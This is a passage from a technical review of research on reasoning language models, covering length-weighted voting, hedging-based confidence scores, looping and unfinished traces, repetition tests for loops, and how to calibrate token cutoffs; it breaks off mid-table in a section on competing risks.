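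This result doesn't contradict the success of short answers, because selecting and weighting can treat the same eight answers very differently. Suppose five responses of 11,200 tokens answer 12, and three of 8,000 tokens answer 15. Standardise the lengths with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 4,000, and weight each vote by 1/(1 + e*ˡ*), where *l* is the standardised length. The long responses then count for 0.43 each and the short ones for 0.62:

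| Rule | Votes for 12 | Votes for 15 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Weighted by length | 2.13 | 1.87 | 12 |
| Three shortest only | 0 | 3 | 15 |

The weights narrow the gap without changing the result. Selection gives five of the responses a weight of zero, so it overturns the majority far more easily, whether the majority is right or wrong. Althoubi's weighted votes agreed with the plain majority 98.5% of the time, and the study didn't test selection. Its results therefore reveal little about selection, which often changes the answer.

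Because the two votes rarely disagreed, the test could easily miss a small benefit. When they did disagree, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The average gain was 0.15 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark and 0.61 points on the 90-problem one.

In *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026) report consistent gains from weighting by length in tests on 11 models and 8 datasets. Their method starts with the weights in the example above and adjusts them for each question. It labels the responses that match the majority answer as right and the others as wrong, then refits two numbers that set how steeply the weight falls with length and where the fall is centred. It uses the new weights for that question's vote and as the starting point for the next question.

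The refitting needs no answer key and takes less than a millisecond, whereas sampling four responses to one AIME problem took about an hour on a single processor. However, the labels are wrong whenever the majority answer is wrong. The reported gains are compatible with Althoubi's results, because a small improvement can recur across many tests without being significant in any one. Parascandolo and colleagues also object to selecting only the shortest responses, since some long responses are correct and would be discarded.

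A rule of this kind can choose only from the answers in the sample. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, the majority of 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and the 16 included the right answer 87.7% of the time, so even a perfect rule would have gained at most 9.3 percentage points over the majority vote. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time.

The errors that reasoning models still make are harder to outvote because their wrong answers tend to match. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are the same. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it was 0.379 with thinking off and 0.509 with thinking on, and it rose in all ten such comparisons. Thinking also left fewer problems for a vote to correct, as the share on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

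### Signals from the text and the probabilities

Counting the hedging words in a trace may add little to measuring its length, since longer traces contain more of them. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found an AUROC of 0.807 for the hedge count. This fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, after a statistical adjustment that removed whatever length could predict. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611, so the conclusion depends somewhat on the adjustment.

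Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, compare hedging with checking instead. Their ratio is

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedging expressions ÷ (checking expressions + 1)

where checking expressions include "let me check" and "substitute back". Both counts tend to grow with the trace, so dividing one by the other removes some of the effect of length. The SelfDoubt score standardises the ratio and the model's stated confidence and adds them, with the ratio counting against the response. Pandey and colleagues tested it on seven models and three benchmarks, all multiple choice:

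| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.696 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.751 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.775 |
| SelfDoubt | 0.790 |

SelfDoubt's lead over the sum of length and stated confidence was not statistically significant overall, but it was significant for the four open-weight models, whose full traces were available. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the providers share only summaries of the reasoning. On these summaries, the sum did slightly better than SelfDoubt, at 0.788 against 0.778. Length alone averaged 0.726, so it remains usable when a provider hides the full trace.

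Traces with no hedging expressions were right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all responses. They made up a quarter of the total, though the share varied from 0.9% for Gemini to 53% for Claude. Such traces are likely to be short, so a fair test of the no-hedging rule would compare them with an equal number of the shortest traces. Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 apparent errors in this group, judged only 8 to be genuine, and put the true accuracy at 99.4%. They didn't recheck the 1,330 answers marked right, some of which may have been wrong, so 96.1% is the safer figure.

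For live use, the SelfDoubt system accepts any response whose trace contains no hedging, and any other response whose SelfDoubt score is above average. It answered 71% of the questions, and 89.7% of those answers were correct. The word lists, means and standard deviations came from 90 traces per model, without an answer key.

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can also track how its uncertainty changes during a trace. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) computed several measures of uncertainty at every token. They summarised each measure by its average early, midway and late in the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less linearly in correct traces than in incorrect ones. Classifiers trained on these features reached an AUROC of up to 0.807 on GSM8K, but on ProntoQA,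 a set of logic puzzles, they performed close to chance for two of the five models.

Unlike length, this method requires access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers for training. The models tested were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. However, the method can give a score earlier. On GSM8K, the best classifier reached 0.801 from the first 300 tokens, whereas the length of a response is known only when it ends.

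## Responses that loop or never finish

Some responses would never end without a cutoff. When a response reaches the limit, the model may still be working towards an answer, as it was when it tested prime numbers in order until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Or it may be stuck in a loop, repeating the same text or steps. The token count is the same in both cases, but a higher limit helps only in the first.

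*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of coding tasks, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. For several combinations of model and task set, more than half of the responses were still reasoning at the limit. Overall, 94% of the traces that reached the limit contained a loop, but only 62% of those from OLMo3-7B did. The models ran at temperature 0, always taking the most likely token, which makes loops more common.

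### What loops look like

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes two loops from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. In one, the problem splits the letters A to L into six random pairs, writes each pair in alphabetical order, and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last pair contains G. The model counts the possible pairings correctly, but then keeps restating that the letters in each pair are in order and never gets any further.

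The other problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly derives that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each sum to 18. It then sets aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still requires the other three even-position digits to sum to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which isn't available. The model identifies the contradiction, starts again and repeats the same steps in varying words, making the same mistake about five more times before making a different one.

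*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) distinguishes numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. Its benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems meant to provoke both, such as long division to hundreds of decimal places. Numerical loops appeared in every kind of model, but statement loops appeared mostly in reasoning models. At temperature 0.6, Qwen3-14B produced statement loops in 5.4% of its responses, compared with 0.2% for its base version.

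Correct answers are sometimes repetitive. Duan and colleagues count repeated digits as a loop if they run past 500 tokens, reasoning that no LoopBench problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of their sample problems asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. A model that correctly wrote out the 700 zeros could be counted as looping.

### How loops start

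Pipis and colleagues trace loops to errors in what a model has learned. Suppose that, at some point in the training traces, the next step is a useful one with probability 1 − *p* and a restatement of something already said with probability *p*. Restating is easy to learn. If the model can't tell the useful step from others that look equally plausible, making *n* candidates in all, training spreads the probability evenly over them:

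each candidate step: (1 − *p*)/*n*  restating: *p*

If the probability of restating is *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5 candidates split the rest equally, each candidate has a probability of 0.14. At temperature 0 the model therefore restates, which brings it back to much the same choice, so it restates again. Three candidates are enough to cause this at this value of *p*.

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on walks through a simple maze. The maze has a starting point, a junction with five branches, and a goal at the end of one branch. The training walks moved towards the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time. At temperature 0, the model went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.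 Shorter branches made the correct turn easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared.

Loops also formed when no step was hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the training walks chose a branch at random on every visit to the junction. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but some were slightly higher, and its top choice stayed the same from one visit to the next 80% of the time. At temperature 0 it kept re-entering the same wrong branches, much like the repeated mistake in the divisibility problem, and reached the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at higher temperatures. When the training walks favoured unvisited branches, the loops disappeared.

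A maze is far simpler than a reasoning trace, but Pipis and colleagues found some direct evidence in the letter-pairing problem. They cut the trace just before its final loop and had each model continue it five times at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped every time and QwQ-32B never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in 34 of QwQ's continuations and one of OpenThinker3's. This evidence comes from one trace on one problem, so it illustrates the explanation more than it tests it.

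### Why loops continue

Once a loop has started, each repetition makes the next more likely. When Pipis and colleagues added looping walks to the maze model's training data, at a rate of one in 1,000, the probability of jumping back to the start climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those walks, it stayed roughly constant. Ordinary training text contains some repeated passages, which could have the same effect on a language model.

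Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Duan and colleagues found that attention in DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model was concentrated on the opening tokens and the most recent ones, including the last 128. When the recent text is already a repetition, most of what the model draws on favours repeating it again. The entropy of the next token fell almost to zero at the start of a loop, so random sampling was unlikely to break it.

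Statement loops often begin before any wording repeats. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences in looping traces by the model's internal state. In the cases they plotted, the trace was already cycling through the same few groups while the sentences still differed. Words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent just before the sentences began to repeat exactly.

### Temperature, model size and distillation

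Raising the temperature reduces looping in most models but rarely removes it. Duan and colleagues measured these loop rates on LoopBench:

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| QwQ 32B | 46% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 29% | 11% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |

They also sampled from more candidate tokens at higher temperatures, so temperature doesn't account for the whole fall. These rates come from problems designed to cause loops. On AIME 2025, no model looped on more than 10% of the problems at temperature 0.6.

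A higher temperature doesn't correct what the model failed to learn. In a version of the maze where the training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 models also wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B, even at temperatures where looping had largely stopped.

The two studies differ on whether looping is linked to model size and distillation. Pipis and colleagues ran nine reasoning models on AIME 2024 and 2025. At temperature 0, loops appeared in 76% of responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, 49% from the 7-billion version and 37% from the 32-billion version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than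 the teacher. Duan and colleagues, however, found no significant link between looping and either size or distillation.

Separating the two kinds of loop explains part of the disagreement. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, statement loops on LoopBench fell from 10.4% to 4.3% at temperature 0.6, but numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%, so the total barely changed. Three of LoopBench's seven problem types require long strings of digits, which competition problems seldom do, so larger models can loop less on AIME without looping less on LoopBench. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* also reports fewer unfinished traces from larger Qwen3 models, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 that often never closed their traces, while larger versions ended much more reliably. Distillation doesn't always make looping worse, since one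 distilled 8-billion-parameter model looped less on LoopBench than Qwen3-8B did.

Loosening the checks in speculative decoding can also lengthen traces. This method speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested looser checks that accept drafted tokens the standard check would reject. Responses became 1.54 times as long on average, though the median increase was 8%, and some traces reached the length limit before giving an answer.

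### Thirty-one responses in 45,000

Loops can be very rare and still use a lot of compute. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) sampled 30 responses from each of three models to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, 45,000 in all, with a limit of 65,536 tokens and a temperature of 0.6. Two of the models, Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super, are reasoning models from NVIDIA, and the third, Llama 3.3, is not a reasoning model.

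| | Llama 3.3 70B | Nemotron Nano 9B | Nemotron Super 49B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Median length, tokens | 463 | 1,890 | 2,249 |
| Responses that reached the limit | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Of these, ending in exact repetition | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| Share of all tokens in responses at the limit | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Share of squared length in responses at the limit | 60.2% | 11.4% | 12.8% |

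Only 31 responses reached the length limit, and 25 of them were repeating the same text verbatim at that point, including four that were repeating a single token.

The last row estimates the computation used for attention. For each new token, the model computes attention over all the earlier ones, so this computation grows with the square of the response's length. A response of 65,536 tokens is about 142 times as long as Llama's median response, so its squared length is about 20,000 times as large. As a result, six of Llama's 15,000 responses account for 60.2% of its estimated total. The estimate leaves out computation that grows in proportion to length, and it is too high for Nano because most of Nano's layers don't compute attention over all earlier tokens.

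The run times also suggest that some responses looped. Llama finished its first 14,989 responses in 31 minutes, and the last 11 took almost 40 minutes more. Chen had also planned to include Llama 3.1 8B, but stopped the run after three hours, when it had finished only 4,565 of 15,000 responses. Nobody inspected those responses, so loops are a likely but unconfirmed cause.

Chen then calculated what lower limits would have done to the same responses:

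| Limit | Llama 3.3 70B | Nemotron Nano 9B | Nemotron Super 49B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192: right answers lost | 0.01% | 4.64% | 7.33% |
| 8,192: tokens saved | 5.4% | 11.6% | 16.4% |
| 16,384: right answers lost | 0.00% | 0.51% | 1.19% |
| 16,384: tokens saved | 4.3% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| 32,768: right answers lost | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 32,768: tokens saved | 2.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Halving the limit to 32,768 would have cut off two correct answers from Nano, five from Super and none from Llama. These figures come from one fairly easy benchmark, and harder problems need a higher limit.

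Length also separated wrong answers from right ones well. Nano's median wrong response was 9,924 tokens long, and its median right response was 1,833. For Super, the medians were 12,265 and 2,184. The AUROC for identifying wrong answers by length was 0.89 for Nano, 0.88 for Super and 0.82 for Llama. Wrong answers made up 3.9% of the two reasoning models' responses but about 15% of their tokens.

Chen marked responses that reached the limit as wrong, but there are too few of them to explain these results. Nine of Nano's 580 wrong responses and 16 of Super's 587 had reached the limit. Leaving them out would lower either AUROC by less than 0.01. The signal therefore comes almost entirely from responses that finished. Differences in difficulty among the 500 problems probably account for part of the signal.

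### Warnings before a loop starts

Stopping a loop before it begins would save the most tokens, but attempts to predict loops have had limited success. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tried to predict after 150 tokens whether a trace would end. They ran DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model on 200 AIME problems at temperature 0, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. In their first run, 56.5% of traces ended. The answer was right in 96.5% of those traces and 11.5% of the rest.

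To predict which traces wouldn't end, they ran the problems again and recorded the model's hidden states, the numbers that each of its 28 layers computes at each token. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's state at token 150. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.608, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across five test groups, which means its classifier ranked a trace that wouldn't end above one that would about 61% of the time.

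This is very weak evidence of a warning signal. Picking the best of 28 layers raises the figure. Oladri and colleagues also flipped any AUROC below 0.5, so 0.45 became 0.55 and guessing would score above 0.5. If they did this separately for each test group of 40 traces, guessing would average about 0.58. They also tried nine positions between 50 and 300 tokens, where hidden states beat a classifier based on entropy and repeated phrases by an average of 0.035 (*p* = 0.063). With one model and 200 problems, this difference could be due to chance.

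The limit of 10,000 tokens makes the result even harder to interpret, because some of the unfinished traces may still have been making progress. Many were probably loops, since Pipis and colleagues found loops in 49% of this model's AIME responses at temperature 0 with a limit of about 30,000 tokens.

Duan and colleagues got clearer warnings by monitoring the whole trace. A classifier gives each sentence a score *x*, which is higher when the hidden state resembles a loop, and a running total *S* adds up the excess over *r*, the average score in normal traces:

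*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*)

The alarm goes off when *S* stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, an average of 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces.

Those false alarms would far outnumber the correct ones in ordinary use. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 responses loop, and the detector catches 74% of the loops but also raises false alarms on 24% of the other responses. It would raise 74 correct alarms and 2,376 false ones, so most of the responses stopped by an alarm would not have looped.

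De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested ways of detecting loops in three models without reasoning training, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They fixed the false-alarm rate in advance at 5% of healthy responses. A rule based only on length had an almost perfect AUROC, because every looping response ran to the limit, but it gave no warning until the response had used all its tokens. Rules based on repeated text warned before a loop little more often than random alarms would. Classifiers based on hidden states warned before most loops in two of the models, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead, but in the third they mostly reacted after the loop had begun.

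### A test for exact repetition

It is much easier to recognise a loop that has already started, and this takes only the generated tokens. Chen's test, which he applied to finished responses, can also run during generation:

1. Once a response has passed 4,096 tokens, take its last 4,096 tokens, and do this again every thousand tokens or so.
2. For every distance *d* from 1 to 2,048, compare each token with the one *d* places earlier in that stretch, and calculate the share that match.
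3. If at least 95% match for some *d*, treat the response as a loop.

For example, in the sequence 7 1 4 7 1 4 7 1, every comparison matches at a distance of 3 and none matches at a distance of 1. The full check takes at most about 6.3 million comparisons, which is much less computation than generating a single token with a model of several billion parameters. A match at a distance of 2,048 requires only two copies of a passage. Twist and colleagues require at least three, which would limit the distance here to 1,365.

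The test triggers about 4,000 tokens after the loop begins. If a loop starts at token 5,000, generation would end at around 9,100 tokens instead of 65,536, reducing the squared length by 98%.

The loop test's miss rate is known only roughly. The test did not flag six of the 31 responses that reached Chen's limit. All six had very few distinct tokens in their last 4,096, so they may have been loops with small variations. If so, the test missed 19% of the loops. It would also miss loops like the one in the divisibility problem, where the steps repeat in different words.

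A check on vocabulary can catch some of the inexact loops. *EMO* (2026) combines such a check with a search for short exact cycles. After 4,000 tokens, the check stops a response if the rate of new tokens stays below a tenth of its earlier level in three consecutive stretches of 200 tokens. On a calibration set from small Llama models, the combination caught 97% of looping responses and stopped no normal ones. Results on new responses could be worse if the same set was used to choose the thresholds.

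Loosening the test for loops soon produces false alarms. Pipis and colleagues say a response loops if some run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. This test flagged 4% of QwQ-32B's responses at temperature 0, while a looser one that required a run of ten tokens to appear only ten times flagged 49%. They read responses that only the looser test had flagged and found that nearly all were normal, and many reused a long algebraic expression.

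A strict repetition test risks far fewer false stops than a length limit low enough to save the same tokens. A limit of 8,192 tokens would have cut off at least 1,050 of Nemotron Super's right answers. Super gave only 587 wrong responses in total, so even if all of them had exceeded the limit, nearly two-thirds of the responses cut off would have been right. For both Nemotron models, every response that ended normally had more distinct tokens in its last 4,096 than any unfinished response, so repetition completely separated the two groups.

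The separation was less clear for Llama, where five long responses repeated themselves and then stopped on their own. Tables, code and long decimals can also repeat for good reason, so it makes sense to try the test on finished responses from the intended task before using it to stop responses early.

The test also needs access to the reasoning trace, which some providers hide. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports 942 unfinished responses to clinical cases, of which 928 had no visible text to check. The other 14 were coherent analyses cut off mid-sentence, and a repetition check flagged none of them. Because these 14 had got past the hidden reasoning and begun a visible answer, they are weak evidence about whether the other 928 were looping.

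A looping trace may already contain the right answer. Phi-4-reasoning often solves a problem and then repeats that it will present the answer in plain text, which may be why it looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. Duan and colleagues interrupted numerical loops with an instruction to conclude. Depending on the model, 58% to 80% of the traces then ended within 4,000 tokens, but they did not report how many of the answers were right.

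## Setting a fixed length cutoff

A repetition test catches only loops, so an operator still needs a limit for other long responses. The simplest is a single cutoff for every response, which works without access to the text. In Chen's experiment, a generous cutoff of 32,768 tokens would have lost only seven right answers in 45,000 responses. A lower cutoff saves more tokens but also stops more responses that would have been right.

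### Accuracy under a cutoff

A truncated response can still count as right if someone recovers an answer from its text. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, therefore split the accuracy under a cutoff *C* into two parts:

accuracy = *F* × *p* + (1 − *F*) × *q*

Here *F* is the share of responses that finish within *C* tokens, *p* is the accuracy of those responses, and *q* is the accuracy of the answers recovered from the rest.

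Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, using all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and a cutoff of 512 tokens. Only 37.4% of the responses finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the others, 31.8% yielded a right answer:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

With thinking mode off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same cutoff and used 152 tokens on average. Thinking mode's score caught up only at a cutoff of 2,048 tokens.

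The 99.0% figure cannot be used to predict results at a higher cutoff, because responses that finish within 512 tokens mostly answer easy questions. A higher cutoff also includes responses to harder questions, so *p* tends to fall as *F* rises.

*q* depends on how the software recovers answers. When it found no marked final answer, it took the last number in the text. Only 6.1% of the responses contained a marked answer, so this fallback supplied most of the answers, even for responses that had finished. An evaluator who marked every truncated response wrong would set *q* to zero and report 37.0% for the same run.

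The formula is true by definition, so it can't fail to match the measured accuracy. Its use is in planning, because a small pilot can estimate all three quantities. Nie and colleagues drew 20 random pilots of 50 GSM8K questions and predicted the accuracy at several cutoffs with a typical error of about 3.5 points. Rearranging the formula also gives the share of responses that must finish to reach a target accuracy *A*:

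*F* = (*A* − *q*) / (*p* − *q*)

Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% without thinking mode. Thinking mode would match that score if *F* were (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or about 91%. This is a rough estimate, since *p* and *q* also change with the cutoff.

A cutoff that suits one model can be far too low for another. At 512 tokens, only 0.7% of the larger Qwen3.5 27B's thinking responses finished. Its accuracy was 18.4% with thinking on and 95.5% with it off.

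Harder questions have the same effect. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) limited Qwen3-8B to 4,096 tokens on each of 500 problems from DAPO, a mathematics collection. The model answered 7.6% correctly and 0.4% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other 92%.

An average length close to the cutoff is a sign that many responses are being truncated. In the GSM8K run, the average was 460 tokens under a cutoff of 512. In *Settle* (2026), a study of training models to stop reasoning sooner, responses averaged 2,314 tokens with a cutoff of 2,560, and 80.8% of the forced answers were right.

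### How the model's accuracy changes the result

A cutoff can stop a much larger share of the wrong responses than of the right ones, and still stop more right responses than wrong ones. Suppose that half of a model's wrong responses and 5% of its right ones run past the cutoff. For 1,000 responses, the result depends on how often the model is right:

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 96% of the time |
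|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses stopped | 100 of 200 | 20 of 40 |
| Right responses stopped | 40 of 800 | 48 of 960 |
| Share of stopped responses that were right | 29% | 71% |

Length separates wrong responses from right ones equally well in both columns, and its AUROC could be identical, but the more accurate model has few wrong responses to stop. If *w* is the share of wrong responses that exceed the cutoff and *r* is the share of right ones, the cutoff stops equal numbers of each when accuracy is *w*/(*w* + *r*). In this example, that is 0.50/0.55, or 91%. When a model's accuracy is above its break-even point, the cutoff stops more right responses than wrong ones. Nemotron Super, for example, was right 96.1% of the time, and most of the responses that a limit of 8,192 tokens would have stopped were right.

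A cutoff that removes more right answers than wrong ones can still be worthwhile if wrong answers do enough harm. At 80% accuracy, the cutoff removes 40 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Ignoring the tokens saved, this is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. At 96% accuracy, it removes 48 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so a wrong answer would have to do more than 2.4 times as much harm. A cutoff chosen to filter out errors therefore needs reassessing whenever a better model replaces the old one.

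### Choosing the cutoff from measured lengths

An operator can decide in advance what share of responses the cutoff may stop, and work back to the number of tokens. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, describe a way of doing this that comes from a branch of statistics called conformal prediction:

1. Run the model on *n* questions like the ones it will face, and record the length of each trace.
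2. Choose *α*, the largest acceptable chance of stopping such a trace.
3. Sort the lengths from shortest to longest and take number *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Stop any new trace that grows longer than this.

With 199 calibration traces and *α* = 5%, *k* is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the cutoff is the 190th shortest length. If the new trace comes from the same source as the other 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. The rule stops it only if it lands in the last ten places, which has a 10/200, or 5%, chance of happening.

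The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the length distribution. It requires at least 19 traces at *α* = 5% and 99 at *α* = 1%, because with fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and there is no cutoff. The traces must also be independent, so only one can come from each question.

The 5% is an average over all possible calibration sets. If the traces in a particular set happen to be shorter than usual, its cutoff will stop more than 5% of new traces. The standard deviation of the actual rate is about 1.5 percentage points with 199 calibration traces and about 0.5 points with 1,999.

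Xie and colleagues wanted to stop models from reasoning at length about questions that lack the information needed to answer them, rather than to catch wrong answers. One example is a word problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, cut down to its last sentence, which asks how much she makes at the market each day. They calibrated on complete, answerable questions and counted any stop on an answerable question as false. Since they kept all the traces, the guarantee limits how often the rule stops a trace on an answerable question, whether that trace would have reached a right or wrong answer.

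Calibrating on right responses alone guarantees that the cutoff stops at most 5% of responses that would have been right. This requires an answer key, and it usually gives a lower cutoff because right responses tend to be shorter. For the model that is right 80% of the time, the cutoff that 5% of right responses exceed stops 140 of 1,000 responses. Calibrating on all responses with the same 5% target would stop about 50.

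If a cutoff is calibrated without an answer key and stops 5% of all responses, it can lose at most five right answers per 100 questions. Calibrating on right responses only lowers that maximum to 5% of the right answers, which is four per 100 questions at 80% accuracy.

A length limit during calibration may truncate some responses. If the cutoff is set from the lengths of all responses, the truncated ones can be ranked as the longest, because they are longer than any that finished under the limit. If it is set from correct responses only, it is unknown which truncated ones would have been correct, and leaving them all out makes the cutoff too low. A high limit during calibration keeps the number of truncated responses small.

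*Conformal Thinking* (2026) describes a more flexible version, in which the operator chooses a loss to limit and a bound on it. The method uses graded questions to find the stopping thresholds that keep the loss within that bound, then selects the most efficient one. For a length cutoff, the loss could be the share of all questions on which the cutoff stops a correct response. With 199 graded questions and a bound of 5%, at most nine correct responses to those questions may exceed the cutoff. The bound allows 200 × 0.05 = 10, but one is reserved for the new question, as Chen and Li do when they use the same method to limit wrong answers.

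### Calibrating on one test and using the cutoff on another

The guarantee fails when new questions need longer or shorter traces than the calibration questions did. Xie and colleagues calibrated 12 reasoning models on 200 GSM8K questions with *α* = 5% and applied the cutoffs to six other tests. Each test had complete questions and versions with information missing:

| Test | Complete questions stopped | Incomplete questions stopped |
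|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC, drawn from GSM8K | 4.5% | 32.2% |
| UMWP, simpler word problems | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| MMLU, mathematics only | 12.9% | 39.9% |
| MiP, drawn from MATH-500 | 20.7% | 61.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without mathematics | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| GPQA | 42.4% | 32.1% |

The target held on GSM-MC, whose questions come from the same source as the calibration set. On UMWP, the traces were so short that the cutoff rarely stopped one. On GPQA, it stopped 42.4% of the complete questions, more than eight times the target. Not all of those stops prevented a right answer, since models get many GPQA questions wrong.

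On the last two tests, the cutoff stopped complete questions more often than incomplete ones, the opposite of what was intended. The incomplete questions that were still answerable don't seem to explain this. GPT-5.4 Pro judged 43 of 50 incomplete GPQA questions to be unanswerable, and on those 43, the cutoff stopped 39.0% of the incomplete versions and 54.8% of the complete ones. Perhaps the full question gives a model more material to work through. Rules that search the trace for phrases about missing information kept false stops below 6% on both tests.

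The remedy is to recalibrate for each new task. This is cheap when the calibration uses all responses, because it requires only their lengths.

### Losses on hard questions

Even a cutoff calibrated on the right task can concentrate its false stops on hard questions. Suppose a model would give 1,000 right answers without a cutoff, 100 of them to hard questions. A false-stop rate of 5% allows the cutoff to stop 50 of the 1,000. If all 50 are answers to hard questions, the cutoff loses half of the right answers to those questions, although the average false-stop rate is still 5%.

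Some concentration of this kind is likely, because right answers to harder questions take more tokens. Nie and colleagues measured the accuracy of Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on at each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. Here are three of them:

| Level | Cutoff 512 | Cutoff 1,024 | Cutoff 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 11.6% | 44.2% | 81.4% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 21.0% | 50.5% |
| 5 (hardest) | 2.2% | 6.7% | 21.6% |

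Accuracy would be lower at Level 5 than at Level 1 even without a cutoff, so the gap between the rows overstates the effect of truncation. The change along each row is more informative. Doubling the cutoff from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens nearly doubled accuracy at Level 1 and more than tripled it at Level 5, though most Level 5 problems remained unsolved. The exact figures are uncertain, since this run scored 44.0% overall at 2,048 tokens and another on different hardware scored 54.8%.

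Repeated attempts provide clearer evidence. Jiang and colleagues counted how often at least one of several attempts at a question was right and finished before the cutoff. These are averages over their ten models:

| Cutoff | At least one right in 5 attempts | At least one right in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 1,024 | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| 2,048 | 92.0% | 93.8% |
| 4,096 | 94.4% | 95.8% |

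With a cutoff of 512 tokens, five extra attempts added only three points, because the cutoff stopped nearly every attempt at the same questions. A single attempt with a cutoff of 4,096 tokens was right 87.3% of the time, which is more often than five attempts at 1,024 tokens produced at least one right answer. An operator who lowers the cutoff to free up tokens for extra attempts can therefore get no right answers to the hard questions.

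Separate cutoffs help if the operator can sort questions before generation, for example by subject or exam level. Calibrating each cutoff on lengths from its own group makes the guarantee hold within that group, but requires a calibration set for every group. Questions within a group still differ in difficulty.

The same caution applies to guarantees about wrong answers. Chen and Li calibrated a rule that withholds doubtful answers so that, on average, at most 6.5% of all questions would get a wrong answer. On DAPO, with a 4,096-token limit, 33.9% of the questions got right answers and 7.1% got wrong ones, slightly above the target. But only 41.0% of the questions got an answer at all, so 17% of the answers a user would have seen were wrong.

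### Right and wrong endings as competing risks

Jiang and colleagues model how the chances of a response ending in a right or wrong answer change as it gets longer. They use competing risks, a method from medical statistics that describes patients who may die of any one of several causes. The model has a hazard for each outcome, which is the rate at which responses still running at a given length finish with that outcome.

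Here is an invented example with 1,000 responses and a cutoff of 4,000 tokens:

| Tokens | Running at the start | Finish right | Finish wrong | Right hazard | Wrong hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 40% | 2% |
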